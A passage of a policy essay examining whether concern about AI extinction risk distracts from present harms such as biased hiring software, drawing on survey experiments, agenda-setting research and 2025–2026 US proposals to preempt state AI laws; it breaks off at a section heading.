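Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether concern about extinction makes the public worry less about present harms. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before analyzing the data so that they could not choose convenient ones afterwards. They recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and nobody could join more than one experiment.

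Each experiment had four groups. Three read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about either AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would respond to differences in content rather than tone.

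The questions changed as the researchers noticed problems with them:

- **Study 1** (February 2024, 3,000 Americans) asked how likely it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, various harms. Hoes and Gilardi later realized that this question about "capability" might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be.
- **Study 2** (May 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons) therefore asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be.
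- **Study 3** (June 2024, 4,800 Americans) asked about capability, likelihood and impact. Participants rated every statement in each category, whereas those in the earlier studies had rated one chosen at random.

The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines on people's ratings, with adjusted p-values in brackets. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least that large by chance if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had 69 hypotheses, so three or four would be expected to pass that test by chance alone, and they adjusted the p-values upwards to allow for this.

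| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 on a 1–5 scale (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 on a 1–5 scale (0.01); +0.31 on a 1–10 scale (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 on a 1–5 scale (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 on a 1–5 scale (0.22); +0.14 on a 1–10 scale (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | – | +0.36 on a 1–10 scale (0.37) | +0.07 on a 1–10 scale (0.71) |
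| Impact of immediate harm | – | −0.42 on a 1–10 scale (0.051) | +0.11 on a 1–10 scale (0.67) |

The headlines about extinction made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Nearly all the ratings for immediate harm also rose slightly, and the only clear change in them, in Study 1, was an increase. They should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms. Reading about extinction may have made some people more suspicious of AI in general.

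The exception is the 0.42-point drop in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the usual cutoff of 0.05 and not very different from 0.049. Taken alone, this result would be fair evidence of distraction.

The drop in Study 2 did not recur in Study 3, which had more participants and more complete ratings and produced an estimated rise of 0.11 points. Hoes and Gilardi report an unadjusted p-value of 0.45 for this estimate, which implies that the true effect was probably between a fall of about 0.18 points and a rise of about 0.40. So a drop as large as the one in Study 2 looks unlikely among Americans, though a very small one is possible. Half of the people in Study 2 were British, so a difference between the two countries might explain why the results differed, but so might chance.

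In Study 3, people in all four groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about the same. Across the studies, bias, misinformation, job losses and other ethical problems remained the public's top concerns even after people had read about extinction.

These are good experiments, but the evidence doesn't justify the confidence of the article's title. Participants read five short items and then answered questions, while the critics are worried about years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every harm nine out of ten, whereas senators have limited time for hearings and must choose between topics. Because the immediate harms included misinformation and job losses as well as bias, worry about discrimination could have fallen without changing the overall result much.

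Hoes and Gilardi measured public concern after brief exposure to headlines. Their experiments did not test whether concern about extinction draws officials away from work on present harms.

### Which harms make people act

Because people can worry about a problem for years without acting on it, Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, tested which of AI's harms would make people willing to act. It had sought funding for experiments in both Britain and the United States, according to its *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. In March 2026, it ran a trial involving 3,467 British adults and 11 arguments about AI, on subjects including algorithmic bias, surveillance, job losses and extinction.

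On the Lab's index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest score. The index seems to rate each argument relative to the others, since the top one scored 100, so a score of 14 probably doesn't mean that 14 percent of people would act. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, so the trial captured some behavior as well as intentions.

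Anger was more strongly associated with action than fear or anxiety was, according to Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), which gives the Lab's own account of the trial. The article also urges climate funders to support campaigns against data centers, so the high score for environmental damage suits its argument. But the Lab assigned the arguments at random, which makes the ranking harder to dismiss.

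If warnings about extinction motivate people so poorly, they probably aren't drawing many activists away from civil-rights campaigns. But the trial does support a related complaint, that campaigners for AI regulation who spend their few minutes on television talking about extinction may be using the argument least likely to put pressure on a legislator.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) starts from the view that AI could cause catastrophic damage, loss of control or human extinction, and that sensible policies need public support. It recommends that campaigners talk about harms closer to people's lives, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health. If this strategy worked, attention to present harms would help to prevent extinction, whereas the distraction hypothesis predicts that concern about extinction draws attention away from present harms. Civil-rights advocates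 might welcome these campaigners as allies, but they would have reason to ask whether the support would last once Congress had passed a law on catastrophes.

The extinction argument may also be weak partly because of how it is presented. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study in which the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. That story was hypothetical, while the others came from real news reports. People evidently can respond to a future danger when it happens to a particular person. Kamala Harris used the same technique for present harms in her London speech.

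Data centers are the AI issue that has most visibly brought people to public meetings in the United States. In a 2026 Gallup poll reported by Waging Nonviolence, 71 percent of Americans opposed having an AI data center built in their area, while 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant. Opponents of data centers mostly mentioned water, energy, noise, pollution and the lack of local consent. Majorities in both parties were opposed. A civil-rights lawyer who can't get a legislator's attention may therefore be losing it to concern about electricity bills rather than extinction. Present harms also compete with each other for attention, which the distraction hypothesis tends to overlook by treating them as a single group with a common rival.

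Another piece of American evidence comes from message testing by a consultancy. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that respondents supported six policies whether or not they were worried about catastrophic future risks:

- testing of AI systems by the Department of Energy;
- mandatory reporting of worrying incidents by AI laboratories;
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis;
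- stronger export controls on AI chips;
- freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing;
- a bigger role for citizens in decisions about data centers.

This is weak evidence, because the work was meant to find effective messages, but it suggests that politicians may not need to frighten voters about extinction to win support for rules against catastrophes. None of the six policies deals with discrimination, so the results can't show whether support for civil-rights rules depends on what else people fear.

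### How officials divide their attention

Political scientists use the term agenda-setting for how a few problems, out of many, get the government's attention. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, two of the best-known scholars of the subject, start from the fact that officials can't think about everything at once. Governments divide the work among dozens of committees and agencies, which deal with different problems at the same time, and most problems stay at that level for years. But a president or the leaders of Congress can handle only a few subjects at a time, so when a scandal or an accident pushes a problem up to them, another has to wait.

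This theory makes the distraction hypothesis more precise. Lawyers at the EEOC don't stop investigating an employer because another department is testing whether a chatbot can help make a pathogen. The two concerns compete when both need something in limited supply, such as a vote in the full Senate, a place in the annual defense bill or a party leader's time. They may also compete for the few congressional staff who understand AI, in which case extinction would compete with algorithmic discrimination more directly than farm policy does.

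Attention to AI can grow, however. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports that members of Congress proposed 88 AI-related bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023, the year of the extinction statement. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, an increase of 440 percent, and enacted 14. Many of the new state laws dealt with present uses of AI, such as policing, profiling and deepfakes in political advertising. ChatGPT probably explains most of the growth, but talk of extinction didn't stop legislators from working on other harms.

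Those totals do not separate bills by type of harm, so they cannot show whether discrimination received less attention. Suppose that 20 of the 88 federal bills in 2022 had been about discrimination, and 30 of the 181 in 2023. (The 20 and 30 are invented.) The number of discrimination bills would have risen by ten, while their share fell from 23 percent to 17 percent. An advocate could call that progress or distraction, depending on whether she cared about the number or the share.

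A proper test would sort bills, hearings, budgets and staff by the harm they address, for several years before and after May 2023. It would also have to account for other causes, such as elections and changes of party control. Hearings would probably be more informative than bills, because a member can introduce a bill with almost no effort, while a hearing on one subject takes up committee time that could have gone to another.

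The evidence on officials' priorities is patchy. Much of the May 2023 Senate hearing was about more immediate problems than extinction, and only one of Schumer's nine AI forums had "doomsday" in its title. Swoboda and colleagues also note that President Biden's 2023 executive order dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. They rely on a review from late 2023 that looked for signs of distraction in policy, web searches and charitable grants.

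According to that review, the bipartisan bills of the previous six months covered subjects such as deepfakes, election interference and workers' rights. That is reasonable evidence that Congress had not forgotten present harms, although discrimination was not one of the subjects listed. The clearest sign that concern about extinction was drawing attention away from present harms came from the British government's AI safety summit that November. Three of its four sessions on risk were about subjects related to existential risk, and the other covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organizers said that existing international and domestic bodies were better placed to deal with bias.

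The review also reported that in August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. The worst fears about funding had not come true by then, but a few grants from one foundation are weak evidence of what Congress spends, and foundations can take more than a few months to change their priorities.

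The search data were ambiguous. In the author's statistical model, interest in existential risk slightly raised searches about algorithmic bias, but the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. It also appeared to lower searches about copyright, although those searches were higher after existential risk made the news than before. The author acknowledged that the model left out likely causes, and concluded that the dispute was a substitute for a more basic one about how big the risks are. That seems right about many of the people involved, since people who expected AI to kill them would not call warnings about it a distraction.

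Advocates on both sides may feel the competition more than officials do, because the advocates share so little money. *AI in on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) says that less than 0.1 percent of global AI funding goes to civic safety initiatives, and describes the groups involved as split between those focused on immediate harms and those focused on extinction. Even if one side took all of the other's money, the industry would still far outspend it.

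The largest recent fall in official attention to discrimination came in 2025, when the Trump administration retreated from disparate impact because it objected to the doctrine itself. Two months earlier, Vice President Vance had played down AI safety in Paris. If talk of extinction were the main thing keeping officials from civil-rights work, a White House that disliked such talk should have done more of that work.

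Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in the spring of 2022, and another 504 in May and June of 2023. The second survey came when AI extinction risk was in the news, soon after Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI and at about the time of the Center for AI Safety's statement.

Most of the officials expected AI to increase surveillance (83 percent) and misinformation (69 percent) between 2025 and 2050. They were much less sure how it would affect bias in their communities, with 21 percent saying they didn't know and 28 percent giving a neutral answer. Still, across the two surveys, 52 percent agreed that bias audits for AI used in employment decisions would benefit the country, and 72 percent wanted regulation to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. More officials opposed than supported a ban on police use of facial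 recognition.

Between 2022 and 2023, the share of officials who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent, and among Republicans from 43 to 68 percent. Support for particular policies, including bias audits, did not change significantly. If the news about extinction had drawn these officials' attention away from discrimination, one might have expected support for bias audits to drop.

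But the survey could easily have missed a modest drop. Hatz and colleagues showed each official only five of fifteen policies, so roughly 170 people a year answered the question about bias audits. With samples that small, a change of less than about ten percentage points could be mistaken for chance. The two surveys also reached different people. The respondents were local officials, most of whom thought their governments were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years. Hatz and colleagues also asked about officials' beliefs rather than how they spent their working hours, and a member of Congress who supports bias audits in a survey might still never find time to vote for one.

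### Whether talk of extinction serves AI companies

Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, have examined the claim of corporate interest in more detail than anyone else cited here. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so the group is not neutral. They reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, it leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
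2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.
3. So it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment did grow, with funding for generative AI rising nearly eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm, which is more likely than the alarm causing the investment. Extra money could also pay for work on those harms.

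They accept that executives are prominent in policy debates, but point out that executives in other industries had the same influence long before anyone worried about AI. Tobacco and energy companies typically used it to play down the dangers of their products. An industry that advertises its product as a possible cause of human extinction is unusual, and is probably inviting more regulation. This is a good point, but the comparison isn't exact, because the danger of a cigarette only makes it a worse product, while investors may take the danger of an AI system as a sign that it is powerful and therefore valuable.

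Their evidence on how companies frame the debate is thinner. They cite Google's chief executive, who in 2024 called biased and inaccurate pictures from the company's image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. They also cite a whistleblower complaint alleging that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from taking safety concerns to regulators. The first example shows that a company will respond to an embarrassing present harm, and the second suggests that a company may try to suppress discussion of risk. Neither shows what companies ask legislators for in private.

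As for politicians, Swoboda and colleagues cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because of the burden on the state's AI companies. He signed another catastrophic-risk bill, SB 53, the following year, which complicates the example. The veto still shows that rules on catastrophic risk can cost the industry enough to matter politically, which counts against the idea that companies would always prefer them.

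They also reject the second step, arguing that attention isn't always zero-sum and that a rule aimed at present harms may reduce existential risk as well. But they concede that there could be some distraction. Someone focused on present harms might want developers to work on removing bias from training data, while someone focused on extinction might think this work would do nothing to prevent it. A developer without the staff or time to address both concerns would then have to choose.

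Companies have also used the distraction hypothesis. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and was skeptical of futuristic predictions. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, criticized the focus on doomsday scenarios around the time of the British summit. Both companies release models that outsiders can download, and strict controls on powerful models could hurt that business. Anyone who distrusts executives' extinction warnings because of their financial interests therefore has the same reason to distrust executives who call those warnings a distraction.

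AI companies' interests differ too much for a single motive to explain them. In 2026 xAI sued to block Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Anthropic proposed a bill to Congress on catastrophic risk that would allow a court to suspend Anthropic's own models, and left discrimination to other laws. Anthropic's bill fits the critics' theory better because it focuses Congress on rare disasters, but a company that only wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to propose a way for the government to take its products off the market.

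The critics' argument about timing is stronger. A rule on a catastrophe that may never happen can cost a developer little today, especially if it mostly requires paperwork, as SB 53 does, whereas liability for every biased hiring decision would cost the developer money immediately. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer rules on catastrophe, whatever they think about extinction. That doesn't make their warnings false. Hinton left his job at Google mainly so that he could speak freely, and many signatories of the extinction statement were academics with no AI company to protect.

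A company could also benefit without distracting anybody. If Congress passed a law on catastrophic AI risk that also overrode state rules on discrimination, the company would escape those rules even if every legislator had thought carefully about both issues.

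## Federal rules on catastrophe and the fate of state civil-rights laws

The main proposals in Congress in 2026 for regulating advanced AI would impose federal duties to prevent catastrophes on companies that build frontier models and, in exchange, override some state AI laws. Democrats have mostly wanted the duties, while Republicans and the industry have mostly wanted the override.

The effect on civil rights depends on which state laws Congress overrides. Suppose a hiring program in Illinois turns down a qualified applicant because of her race. A federal law on bioweapons and escaping AI models leaves her no worse off if it overrides only state laws on those subjects. If it also overrides state laws on hiring software, she loses a protection and gains nothing that helps her get the job. Preventing a pandemic doesn't require overriding hiring laws, and legislators would do it only to win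 someone's vote for the bill.

### The executive order of December 2025

Republicans first tried to override state AI laws with a ten-year moratorium that offered no federal duties in exchange. The Senate struck it from a budget bill on July 1, 2025. By November, Republicans were circulating similar language again, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the Senate vote a clear rejection but expects the pressure to centralize authority to persist.

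When Congress still did not act, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the order's two main threats. The order told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, and states with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund.

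The order cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as its example of a bad law, warning that it might force AI models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. It also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers. In July 2026 the commission voted 2–0 to seek comment on a proposed statement. Under the proposal, a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

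Software that predicts job performance perfectly can fail the four-fifths test, but the business-necessity defense would generally still have applied under Colorado's 2024 act because the act covered only discrimination that was already unlawful. It is also unclear whom a developer deceives by adjusting a hiring score. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, told the commission that it has no authority to preempt state law.

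No court had ruled on the dispute when Colorado replaced its act in May, so the order has mainly served to pressure states. The evidence that this pressure worked is mixed. Colorado's governor had doubts about the act long before the order. The threat to broadband funding influenced Virginia legislators to hold back on AI bills, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). But the Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline to list the "onerous" laws, and legislators in other states kept introducing bills.

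The order also directed officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but leave certain subjects alone, including child safety and states' own purchases of AI. Civil rights was not on that list. The White House released its legislative framework in March 2026, and the technology industry praised it. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the framework would shield developers from lawsuits, override state laws on developer liability and avoid creating a new agency.

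Neither document offered Democrats much, and their votes mattered because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. In June, the Washington Legal Foundation, which favors free markets, concluded that overriding state laws would take a bipartisan compromise (WLF, 2026).

### The Great American AI Act

By then two House members, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had tried to write one. On June 4 they released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, accepted real duties for developers, while Trahan, who had supported more oversight, accepted a broad override of state law. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, examines the draft closely in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026).

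The duties drew heavily on SB 53, California's frontier law. Large developers would publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and could owe up to $1 million a day for violations. The draft added independent auditors licensed by a federal agency, and $100 million a year for the government's AI testing center. Bullock thought this was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but he found a gap in it, since a developer who hired an auditor and handed over the right records might not have to act on the auditor's findings.

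In exchange, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft spared laws that apply to everyone and rules on what happens after a company deploys a model. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document in which Trahan's staff said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". That document (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) adds a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on labeling AI-generated images, and none of these laws is a discrimination law.

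Others read the clause differently. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the frontier laws would survive, which contradicts Trahan's own staff. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, thought the frontier laws might be preempted but many other AI laws would not be affected. Bullock thought courts would preempt more state laws than either reading suggests.

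His argument starts with the wording. Congress has sometimes overridden every state law "relating to" a subject, a very broad phrase. Its law on junk email used "expressly regulates", which covers only laws that name the subject. "Specifically regulating" falls somewhere between the two, and no existing federal override uses it, so judges would have no direct precedent. They would probably look at what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and California had restricted the sale of certain pork. The Court held that the sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses".

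The draft defined development to include choosing training goals, fine-tuning a model and evaluating it before release. Bullock concludes that the draft would override a state law if companies could realistically comply only by changing those things, even if the law was addressed to someone else. He writes that it would "almost certainly" override Colorado's 2026 replacement law and some California privacy rules on automated decisions. He may be too confident about Colorado, because telling a rejected applicant about a decision happens after deployment. The uncertainty is still a problem for civil-rights groups, who would have to wait for a lawsuit to find out which protections they had lost.

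Bullock supported the federal duties but judged the draft worse than nothing because of the override. He was more worried about laws that states might pass from 2027 to 2029 than about existing ones. Limiting the override to three years is less reassuring if AI changes most in those years.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan answered the criticism in July with the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from the larger draft, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The bill would override much less state law than the draft. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states could not place new obligations on AI developers for "frontier AI catastrophic-risk transparency", outside audits and checks, or incident reporting. The bill preserves general laws, rules for people who deploy or use AI,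 laws protecting minors, and states' rules on their own use of AI.

The federal side became stronger at the same time. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days at first, then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on those grounds only through this procedure, which includes a hearing where the secretary must justify the order. This would give Anthropic and its rivals some protection from a repeat of June's sudden export controls.

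In the summary's list, "catastrophic-risk" might describe all three items or only the first, and the difference matters for discrimination law. If it describes only the first, a state might be unable to require developers of hiring software to get an independent bias audit. The summary suggests that it describes all three, since it says the override should match the subjects that the federal rules occupy and names only frontier-safety statutes as targets. A few extra words in the bill would remove the doubt. Courts could also have trouble deciding who counts as a "developer", for example when an employer retrains a purchased model on its own staff records.

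SB 53 and an Illinois hiring law show how much depends on the wording of the federal preemption clause. SB 53 applies to developers. The Illinois law, in force since January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in hiring in a way that has a discriminatory effect and requires them to tell people that they are using it.

| | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Moratorium (2025) |
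|---|---|---|---|
| What states could not regulate | Developers' transparency, audits and incident reporting on catastrophic risk | Development of any AI model, for three years | AI in general, for ten years |
| SB 53's main duties | Fall | Fall | Fall |
| Illinois's rules on AI in hiring | Survive | Probably survive | Fall |
| General state laws against job discrimination | Survive | Survive | Survive |

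The FRONTIER Act would override duties in California law but largely replace them with federal ones, which are sometimes stricter. Illinois would keep its hiring law because that law regulates how AI is used.

The June draft is a harder case, since a court would ask whether the Illinois law works as a command to developers. It probably doesn't, because an employer can comply without anyone retraining a model, by testing the software on its own applicants, changing the passing score or going back to human screening. A law that allowed employers to buy only software whose developer had corrected it for bias before release would look much more like California's pork ban and would probably be struck down. Under the draft, states could therefore punish discrimination after it happened but would struggle to make developers prevent it.

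The moratorium would have blocked the Illinois rules outright. Discrimination would have stayed illegal under general employment law, but the applicant would have lost the notice that software screened her, and without it she would have been unlikely to sue.

At least one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors has since moved even further from the moratorium. On November 19 Trahan published a new summary calling for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand. This would mostly end the conflict with state civil-rights law, but it leaves open who decides which law is more protective, a question Broadband Breakfast also raises. Suppose the federal bill set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California does but protected whistleblowers less. A court could compare the two laws as a whole or one provision at a time, and the two methods might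 give different answers.

A floor also removes much of what Republicans and companies were supposed to get from the trade. A developer that still has to follow the strictest state's rules has little reason to welcome an additional federal law. Trump would also have to sign the bill.

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded no further action as of early September. Unless the bill becomes law before the new Congress convenes in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats will then control.

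### The Senate talks on a duty of care

Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, were negotiating a different bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) described a plan to make companies responsible for designing safe products, with a role for federal courts. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

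The duty of care would cover only catastrophic risks. Cruz wrote that he was working on biological and nuclear threats, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. The bill would not cover an employer's biased software. This omission would not by itself harm civil rights, since a law on nuclear threats does not need to address hiring.

The worrying part of the draft is its override of state AI laws. Stan reported the override but did not say which laws it would cover, and the negotiators had published no text by mid-September. If the override were as narrow as the duty, the result would resemble the FRONTIER Act. If it covered AI laws generally, states would lose their rules on AI in hiring in exchange for federal rules on pathogens.

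In early September the talks seemed close to success. Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) said that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) reported that the senators disagreed about how far to go. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, had publicly raised concerns and has her own framework. Because of the election, Thune and Cruz will be in the minority from January, and Cantwell is the natural candidate to succeed Cruz as the committee's chair.

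### One national standard or fifty

Obernolte and Trahan defended a single standard in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, writing that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines". Obernolte's office also complains that companies face a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's staff worry about small firms as well, noting that California's law on training data applies to developers of any size, including volunteers who publish open-source models.

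Bullock makes a stronger argument for federal rules, based on what governments can do. Illinois now requires audits of frontier developers, but its law gives nobody clear power to write detailed standards for the auditors. The companies pay the auditors, who may therefore compete to be the most lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and revoke their licenses. Few states have the staff to do this for a company in another state, and national security is a federal responsibility.

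These arguments fit frontier models well, because a company trains a model once, sells it everywhere, and can't easily build a separate version for each state. The arguments fit hiring less well, because employers already follow different state laws on wages, leave and discrimination. Still, a company that sells hiring software nationally has a similar complaint, since one product might be unable to satisfy both states if two adopted incompatible mathematical definitions of fairness. Congress could solve that problem with a national rule on hiring software, but most proposals to override state law have not included one.

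Weakening federal protection gives civil-rights advocates another reason to defend state law. *Our Tech, Our Future*, by Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, is a 2026 essay collection published by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a large coalition of advocacy groups. In it, the civil-rights lawyer Damon Hewitt argues that state law is critical for holding technology companies accountable. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, reminds employers that AI tools must comply with state as well as federal law. She advises each employer to test the tools on the employer's own data and to keep monitoring them.

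Burrows's advice is voluntary, and the federal agency she once led is now abandoning disparate impact. State laws that require notices or testing give employers a reason to follow her advice. A broad override of those laws would therefore do more harm in 2026 than it would have in 2023, when the agency was issuing guidance on hiring software. Only some states have such laws, though, so defending them does little for job applicants in other states.

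### The letter of September 16, 2026

Five days after the first reports of the Senate's duty of care, twenty organizations wrote to the Senate's leaders. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, published the letter (ARI, 2026). The signers included AI safety groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, consumer groups such as Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. Five individuals also signed, including Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act.

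They said that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", and they described three demands as the minimum they would accept:

- The government, not the companies, must set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent evaluators must examine advanced models, and audits must be mandatory.
- Federal law must be a floor, so that states can add stricter rules.

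The letter never mentions discrimination or civil rights. A closing sentence names whistleblower protection and further rules on children's use of chatbots as other measures that deserve attention. The floor the letter demands would help protect state hiring laws, but the signers justified it by citing rising concern about advanced AI. Neither the Leadership Conference nor EPIC signed, but that doesn't show that either disagreed, since they may not have been asked or may prefer to write their own letters.

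The coalition looks fairly likely to hold together against a broad override. Several of its members had attacked the June draft on the same grounds. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called overriding state law a "generational mistake" and ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project did mention discrimination, objecting that the draft "trades away existing and future child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws". The sponsors narrowed their override the following month, so the opposition seems to have worked.

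The alliance looks weaker for any other purpose, since the groups began to disagree once the sponsors narrowed the override of state law. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that signed the letter, now backs the FRONTIER Act because the change met its central concern, according to a release from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. ARI was less satisfied, objecting in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Bullock had predicted in the summer that most AI safety advocates, and probably many child-safety advocates, would drop their opposition to a bill that replaced only the states' frontier laws.

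A safety group that wins mandatory audits while state hiring laws are left alone has harmed nobody. A bill with strong audits, an exception for child-safety laws, and an override that still covered hiring software would be a harder test. It could satisfy the safety groups' first two demands and the family groups' main interest. Civil-rights groups would then depend on their allies' commitment to the third demand. The exceptions in these proposals suggest that hiring laws may be easier to bargain away than child-safety laws. The 2025 order and the FRONTIER Act both named children as a group to protect. The FRONTIER Act also leaves hiring laws standing, but through general categories such as "use" and "deployment", which negotiators can trim more easily.

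## Whether the same legal tools can serve both purposes

Congress could put protections against catastrophic risk and discrimination into one law, so that it would not have to give up hiring rules in exchange for pathogen tests. That law would still need tools such as tests, audits and lawsuits, and a tool that works well against one danger may do little about the other. Two hypothetical products illustrate the difference: a frontier model that could guide a nonexpert through making a deadly virus, and a program that ranks job applicants and unfairly favors men.

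### What each set of rules has to settle

| | Model that could help make a virus | Biased hiring program |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the rules bind | The developer | The employer, and sometimes the software's developer |
| What triggers a duty | Computing power used in training, or a worrying test result | Use of the program to decide who gets a job |
| When the duty applies | During training and before release | Every time the employer uses the program |
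| What counts as proof | Tests that stand in for an attack | Records of who applied and whom the employer chose |
| Who may sue | Usually only the government | The rejected applicant as well as the government |
| What the public sees | Summaries, with the dangerous details kept secret | Selection rates and notices, with applicants' names kept private |
| Who has the expertise | Biologists and weapons specialists, many with security clearances | Employment lawyers, statisticians and workplace psychologists |

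In the law of accidents, responsibility often falls on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. *Mapping AI Policy* recommends this as a starting point for AI, though it warns that people will disagree about who that is. For the hiring program, it is often the employer. Suppose the developer tests the program on a sample of applicants, and 50 percent of the men and 45 percent of the women pass. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.9, which is above four-fifths. An employer with too many applicants then raises the passing score, so that only 20 percent of the men and 12 percent of the women pass, and the ratio falls to 0.6. The software hasn't changed, and the developer may never learn what score the employer picked. But the employer can't retrain the program, so there is a good case for rules that bind both the employer and the developer.

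With the virus, the person who chooses to do the harm is the terrorist. The threat of a lawsuit is unlikely to deter someone planning mass murder, who may also be anonymous or abroad. *Mapping AI Policy* suggests that when the law can't easily reach the wrongdoer, governments should act earlier in the chain, where a few companies control the chips, data centers and models. But early controls can also hinder legitimate work. For example, a model that refuses to discuss how viruses spread is less useful to someone developing a vaccine.

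The evidence differs even more. An employer with 400 applicants in a year has 400 real results to examine. Evaluators can't stage a biological attack to see whether a model helps, so they use substitutes, such as checking whether nonexperts do better at a harmless laboratory task with the model than without it. A high score might overstate the danger, because the last steps of making a weapon are harder than the task, while a low one might only mean that the testers asked the wrong questions.

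### The tools one at a time

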